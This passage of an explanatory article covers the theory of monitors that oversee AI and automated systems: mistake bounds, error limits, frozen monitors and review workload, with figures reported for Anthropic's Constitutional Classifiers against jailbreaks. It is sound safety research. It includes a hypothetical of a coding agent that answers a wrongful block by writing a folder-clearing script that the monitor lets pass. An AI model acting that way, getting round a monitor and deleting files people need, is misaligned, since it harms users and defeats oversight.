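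Plaut and colleagues instead start the mentor and the program in the same place and let each follow its own path. They split the difference in reward into what the program loses by choosing worse actions than the mentor would have in the same situations, and what it loses by reaching worse situations, even if the mentor took over there. Any program that avoids catastrophe in the sense above, under every admissible assignment of risks, keeps both parts small. With rewards between 0 and 1 in each round, such a program loses at most (T + 1)R in total reward if its total added risk is at most R, so its average loss per round goes to zero as R does.

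### Paying for tests under an error limit

When errors are serious but not irreversible, limiting their rate may be enough. Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, consider a hospital that can either pay for a test, which reveals whether a patient is sick, or predict the answer from the patient's symptoms. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of patients misclassified so far must stay at or below α throughout the run. At α = 1%, for example, a single error among the first 99 patients would break the limit. The hospital wants to pay for as few tests as possible while staying within it.

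Here a single formula, the *logistic model*, connects the cases without a measure of distance. A patient with features x is sick with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x)), where θ is an unknown list of weights. Patients arrive independently from one unknown distribution, which must spread over all possible feature values without large concentrations or gaps.

If the hospital knew θ and the distribution, it could test every patient whose score θ·x lies between −τ and τ and predict the rest from the sign of the score. An untested patient gets the wrong label with probability 1/(1 + e^|θ·x|), so skipping the patients with the most extreme scores saves the most tests for a given expected number of errors. Baharav and colleagues prove that this policy needs the fewest tests if the error limit has to hold only on average. Their baseline is this policy with the smallest τ that meets the limit.

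Their algorithm, SCOUT, has to estimate what the baseline knows.

1. It estimates θ from the tests of even-numbered patients and the distribution of features from odd-numbered patients, so that errors in one estimate don't affect the other.
2. It lowers α to allow for bad luck and for errors in both estimates, computes τ for this stricter limit, and then widens τ a little more.
3. It tests the patient if the estimated score lies between −τ and τ, and otherwise predicts.

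The safety allowances shrink as the data accumulate. With high probability, SCOUT tests every patient the baseline would test, and the expected number of extra tests grows only about as fast as √T. This holds as long as the baseline tests some fixed share of patients, since those tests supply the data for estimating θ.

In simulations with two or eight features and limits of 5% or 10%, SCOUT's error rate started far below the limit and approached it without exceeding it. The baseline's error rate often exceeded the limit, because the baseline meets it only on average. The simulated patients followed the logistic model, so the experiments don't test cases where the model is wrong.

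The model also limits how many tests the hospital can skip. Because x has length at most 1 and θ has length 1, scores lie between −1 and 1. Even the clearest patient would get the wrong label with probability 1/(1 + e), about 27%. Under a 5% limit, the hospital can therefore leave at most about 19% of patients untested, whatever algorithm it uses. Baharav and colleagues mention wider ranges of scores as a possible extension.

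When errors are irreversible, the method saves almost no tests. A 1% limit allows 10,000 errors in a million cases, and all of them could be misses, because the limit counts misses and false alarms together. Baharav and colleagues suggest separate limits as future work. To rule out every error, the limit α would have to be below 1/T. Each untested patient carries at least a 27% risk of error, so the hospital would have to test practically everybody.

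### When the helper is wrong

All of these methods assume that help arrives before the program has to act. A bank can hold a payment for an hour, but a car can't safely stop in a junction to wait for an answer. The methods differ in how much harm a mistaken helper does.

A program that eliminates rules is the most fragile, since a single wrong answer can eliminate the true rule. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor doesn't have to be right, but the program inherits the mentor's errors, and these compound as a monitor's misses do. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on each case has only a 37% chance of getting through a million cases without one, and a program with zero regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build the application if there is no almost perfectly safe mentor.

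The proof also requires the mentor to follow a fixed policy. It doesn't cover a reviewer who judges the same case differently at the end of a long shift, or a team whose members disagree.

SCOUT tolerates chance variation between similar patients, but it treats every test result as correct. If the test is wrong for 2% of patients, the hospital's real error rate can be up to two percentage points above α, and the hospital could not detect this from SCOUT's records alone.

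## From mistake counts to error rates and review load

The monitors described so far keep learning for as long as they run. Many organisations instead train a monitor, freeze it and deploy it, and want to know how often it will err. A bound on lifetime mistakes doesn't directly give that error rate. On the 1,024 cutoffs, a learner allowed one miss can keep its false alarms to 43, but it changes its rule after every mistake, and we can't tell from the bound which of those rules is good enough to freeze.

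### Choosing which monitor to freeze

In 1989, Littlestone showed how to turn a mistake bound into an error rate when cases are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Balcan and colleagues extend his method to treat misses and false alarms separately. For a monitor that judges single cases, the method works as follows.

1. Run the online learner on a random training sample and correct its mistakes. The learner changes its rule only after a mistake.
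2. Keep a copy of every rule it uses. In the example there are at most 45, the original and one more after each of 44 mistakes.
3. Run all the copies, now frozen, on fresh random cases and count each copy's misses and false alarms.
4. Deploy a copy for which both error rates are low enough.

The test cases must be fresh because the training cases shaped the copies. The designer chooses a target ε for the two error rates combined, and the theorem divides it in proportion to the two mistake bounds:

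miss rate ≤ ε × M−/(M− + M+)

false-alarm rate ≤ ε × M+/(M− + M+)

With one miss, 43 false alarms and ε = 0.05, the frozen monitor misses violations in at most 0.11% of cases and raises false alarms in at most 4.9%. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the designer's accepted risk of an unlucky sample.

The proof compares the number of mistakes expected from a bad learner with the mistake bounds. The training sample has about 8(M− + M+)/ε cases, which is 7,040 in the example (δ = 1% adds about 40). Suppose every copy errs at more than half the promised rate, either in misses or in false alarms. Then for at least half of the training cases, 3,520 of them, the rule in use has the same fault. If the fault is misses, at least two are expected in those cases, but the learner never makes more than one. If it is false alarms, at least 86 are expected, but the learner never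 raises more than 43. Littlestone's argument shows that such a large gap between expected and actual mistakes is unlikely, so at least one copy is probably good. Finding a good copy by testing then takes many cases because misses are rare. At a rate of 0.11%, a monitor misses about one case in 880.

By the same formula, each mistake the bound permits adds about 8/n to the corresponding error rate, where n is the number of training cases. The table applies this to the 1,024 cutoffs with 40,000 training cases.

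| Miss budget in training | Limit on false alarms in training | Miss rate when frozen, at most | False-alarm rate when frozen, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 0 | 20.5% |
| 1 | 43 | 0.02% | 0.86% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.04% | 0.32% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.06% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.10% | 0.12% |

A miss in training does no harm if people check every case before anything happens. A designer can therefore allow more misses in training than in use, and choose the budget by the resulting error rates.

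However, freezing the monitor removes the protection against an adversary. A learning monitor is corrected after it misses a violation, but a frozen one passes the same violation every time. A fraudster who finds a payment that gets through can keep repeating it, and the miss rate measured on random cases no longer applies.

### Systems that react to being flagged

Balcan and colleagues prove their theorem for the harder setting in which a language model retries each step that the verifier rejects. The problems come from a fixed distribution, but the proposed steps can depend on every earlier verdict.

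At each step, the model only needs a probability of at least α of proposing a correct continuation, as long as the verifier has made no mistakes on that problem. With α = ½ and 20 steps, a model working alone could have only about one chance in a million of getting every step right. With a verifier, it can try each step up to 16 times (for δ = 1%), and if the verifier rejects all 16 attempts, the system outputs "I don't know".

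The error rates now apply to whole problems instead of single steps. With the verifier above, the system gives a wrong answer to at most 0.11% of problems, whether they take two steps or 20. It answers "I don't know" on at most 6% of problems, plus any for which the model doesn't meet the condition on α. Most of that 6% comes from the verifier's false alarms.

Training such a verifier may require an expert to label 16 attempts at each of 20 steps, which is 320 proposals per problem, or nearly 2.3 million for 7,100 problems. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the designer has all of them, a program can look up the labels instead.

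#### How a false alarm can cause a miss

Suppose a coding agent asks to delete a temporary file and the monitor wrongly blocks it. The agent then writes a script that clears the whole folder, including files that somebody needs. The monitor has never seen a script like this and lets it pass, so the false alarm has led to a missed violation that would not otherwise have happened.

It is convenient to train the monitor on recordings of the agent working under an expert who judges every action correctly. These recordings never show what the agent does after a wrongful block, because the expert never blocks a harmless action.

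Balcan and colleagues turn this into a lower bound, using the class with two layers of cases that gave the three-level frontier. For a coding agent, the class has a small set of n commands, a fixed share of them violations, and a far larger set with exactly one violation. The learner receives m recorded proposals with correct labels. The agent normally picks from the small set with probability n/(8m) and from the large set otherwise. After a wrongful block, it proposes the large set's one violation half the time and picks as usual the other half.

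On average, only n/8 of the recorded proposals come from the small set. With probability at least 3/8, the learner has seen at most half of the small set's violations and at most half of its safe commands, and has not seen the large set's violation. It then makes errors however it treats the commands it hasn't seen.

- If it flags more than half of the unseen commands in the large set, it raises false alarms on at least a quarter of the agent's proposals.
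- If it passes at least half of the unseen commands in both sets, it misses violations in the small set.
- If it passes at least half of them in the large set but flags more than half in the small set, it wrongly blocks some safe commands. The agent then often proposes the large set's violation, and the monitor passes it at least half the time.

Any monitor trained only on these recordings therefore has either a false-alarm rate of at least 3/64 (about 4.7%) or a miss rate of at least c·n/m. The constant c depends on the share of violations in the small set and is 1/1,024 when that share is one third.

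Alternatively, the agent can react to the learner's verdicts during training while an expert labels what happens. This class has a learner that makes at most one miss in total and at most one false alarm for each safe command in the small set. By the conversion theorem, the miss rate is then of order 1/m, without the factor n, and the false-alarm rate is of order n/m.

The constants make the difference smaller than it sounds. With 100,000 commands in the small set and 20 million training cases, the monitor trained on recordings misses at least 4.9 violations per million cases, unless its false-alarm rate exceeds 4.7%. The monitor trained interactively misses at most 0.4 per million and raises false alarms in at most 2.7% of cases. With fewer than about 8,000 commands in the small set, the lower bound for recordings falls below the upper bound for interactive training, so the two results no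 longer prove that interaction helps.

Interaction also does not reduce the order of the total error. In a related example, Balcan and colleagues show that any learner must make errors at a rate of order n/m when misses and false alarms are counted together. Interactive training replaces misses with false alarms, so its advantage appears only when the two are counted separately. They contrast this with Foster and colleagues (2024), who found that learning from an expert's recordings can match interactive methods under suitable assumptions when all errors count alike.

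The agent in the construction is also unusual because it changes its behaviour only after a wrongful block. If it reacted the same way to justified blocks, recordings that continued past those blocks would also contain the hidden violation, and the learner could learn to flag it. The result is therefore most relevant to agents that respond differently to wrongful blocks than to justified ones.

### Labels that arrive only for flagged cases

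Once a monitor is in use, people often review only what it flags. As noted earlier, the zero-miss rule needs no other labels.

A learner that permits misses, by contrast, needs feedback on the cases it doesn't flag. Suppose that one of a thousand accounts is fraudulent and the monitor passes each account's payments until it learns that the account is fraudulent. With full feedback, the first fraudulent payment corrects it, so it makes one mistake in total. If people check only flagged payments, the monitor never finds out about the first miss, so it can't keep to a budget of one and goes on passing that account's payments for as long as they arrive.

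Helmbold and colleagues fix this by checking some of the passed cases at random. Their method works with any deterministic learner that makes at most M− misses and M+ false alarms with full feedback. Whenever the learner would pass a case, the method flags it anyway with probability p. The learner updates only on the labels it receives.

- Over T cases, the random checks add at most pT false alarms on average.
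- Each time the learner is wrong to pass a violation, a check catches the error with probability p. After M− such corrections it makes no more misses, so on average at most M−(1/p − 1) violations get through.

Setting p = √(M−/T) balances the two and keeps the expected total number of errors to at most

M+ + 2√(T·M−).

For the 1,024 cutoffs with one permitted miss and a million cases, p is 0.1% and the limit is 2,043 errors, of which up to 999 can be misses. With full feedback, the limit was 44.

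If a miss is weighted C times as heavily as a false alarm, the same calculation gives p = √(C·M−/T). At C = 100, the monitor checks 1% of the cases it would have passed, which means up to 10,000 needless checks and up to 99 expected misses. To lower the limit on expected misses to one, it would have to check half of those cases.

The zero-miss rule raises at most 1,023 false alarms, and its guarantee is better than the one for random checks once there are more than about 240,000 cases, even if misses and false alarms count equally. Allowing one miss removed nearly all the worst-case errors with full feedback, but it adds to them over a long run with one-sided feedback.

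For other classes, random checks are much better. If exactly one of a million possible cases is a violation, the zero-miss rule can raise 999,999 false alarms, whereas random checks keep the expected total to 2,000 over a million rounds.

#### Why the square root appears

Suppose a million payments come from 1,000 accounts with 1,000 payments each, and at most one account is fraudulent. Checking one payment from every account causes up to 1,000 false alarms, while leaving an account unchecked risks missing 1,000 fraudulent payments. Either way, the worst case is on the order of 1,000 mistakes, the square root of a million.

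*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that when some candidate is always right, the best expected number of errors can grow at only three rates. The number stays bounded if the zero-miss rule has a finite limit on false alarms, as it does for every finite class, though the bound can still be large (999,999, for example). If the rule has no such limit, errors grow in proportion to √T when the Littlestone dimension is finite and in proportion to T when it is infinite.

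These results allow the monitor to make random checks. For a deterministic monitor, the mistake bound in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* is of order √(L·T·log T), where L is the Littlestone dimension, compared with √(L·T) for a randomised monitor.

Randomising helps more when even the best rule makes errors. If the best rule makes k errors over T cases, then on the harder learnable classes a randomised monitor makes on the order of k + √T errors and a deterministic one makes on the order of √(kT), ignoring logarithms. With k = 100 and a million cases, that is roughly 1,100 errors for the randomised monitor and 10,000 for the deterministic one, ignoring constants as well.

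Raman and colleagues also adapt exponential weights to this kind of feedback. Their version flags a small share of cases at random. To compensate for the labels it never sees, it gives each label it receives more weight the less likely the monitor was to flag that case. For 1,024 rules and a million cases, the regret is at most about 7,900 errors when misses and false alarms count equally, compared with about 1,860 for ordinary exponential weights with full feedback.

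#### Choosing the order of review

A team working through a backlog of payments can choose which to examine first, unlike a monitor, which must take payments as they arrive. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies the backlog setting, where the learner sees all n cases at the start and picks the order, but still gets labels only for the cases it flags.

The cutoffs become easy to learn because the team can start with the highest score and work down, flagging each case until one turns out to be safe. The remaining cases score no higher, so they must be safe too. The whole backlog therefore produces at most one false alarm instead of 1,023.

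The order doesn't help with the fraudulent account, because no account gives any information about another. Devale and colleagues prove that when some candidate is always right, the number of errors has only four possible rates of growth. It can stay bounded, grow without limit but no faster than log n, grow roughly as √n, or grow in proportion to n.

### Base rates and the reviewers' workload

Suppose a monitor judges one million cases a day, ten of which are violations, and raises false alarms on 0.5% of the safe cases. It produces about 5,000 false flags a day. Even if it catches all ten violations, only one flag in 501 marks a real violation. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all takes about 418 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 52 people.

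The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.001% for half of the flags to be correct. A better detection rate would make almost no difference to the workload, because ten violations a day can add at most ten flags.

The frozen monitor from the start of this section would be far worse. Its false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.9%, or nearly 49,000 false flags a day. Its guarantee on misses is also useless here, because it allows misses on up to 0.11% of a million cases, or about 1,100, and there are only ten violations.

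To guarantee at most one expected miss a day, the designer needs a miss rate of one in a million. That requires eight million labelled training cases under the 8/n rule, or eight days of traffic, before any testing. The guaranteed false-alarm rate then falls to 43 a day, which would take three or four hours to review. Both guarantees assume that one of the 1,024 cutoffs is always right. If safe and dangerous cases overlap in their scores, no amount of training will bring both error rates that low.

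Low base rates also make misses hard to measure. Suppose the monitor catches only five of the ten daily violations, and the organisation checks 10,000 of the passed cases at random each day. It will find a missed violation about once every 20 days. To find one a day, it would have to check 200,000 cases, 40 times as much work as reviewing the false flags. If it reviewed only flags, it could easily conclude that the monitor misses nothing, even though the monitor misses half of the violations.

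### Published figures for AI monitors

One example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with the company's language model, Claude, for help making weapons such as chemical and biological ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In Anthropic's tests with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic deployed classifiers of this type with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

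*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses weaknesses in the earlier design, which judged the model's replies without the conversation that led to them. The new system considers both together. A classifier that needs little computation screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to one that needs more, so a false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation. The paper reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a single attack that got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

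The two refusal figures come to about 3,800 and 500 refusals per million conversations. They are only a rough guide to false alarms, because some of the refused requests may have been dangerous. The detection figures are even harder to convert into a miss rate, because the 4.4% comes from artificial attacks and hours of failed attempts don't show what share of real violations gets through.

Neither paper tests a mistake bound. Balcan and colleagues' paper is purely mathematical, and Anthropic revised the system between versions, whereas an online learner changes after each labelled error. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a bound on a deployed AI monitor. A convincing test would need a reliable count of misses over many updates, which means labelling a large sample of the traffic the monitor passed. It would also need a set of candidate rules small enough to give a useful bound,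 and nobody has shown how to find one for classifiers built from large neural networks.
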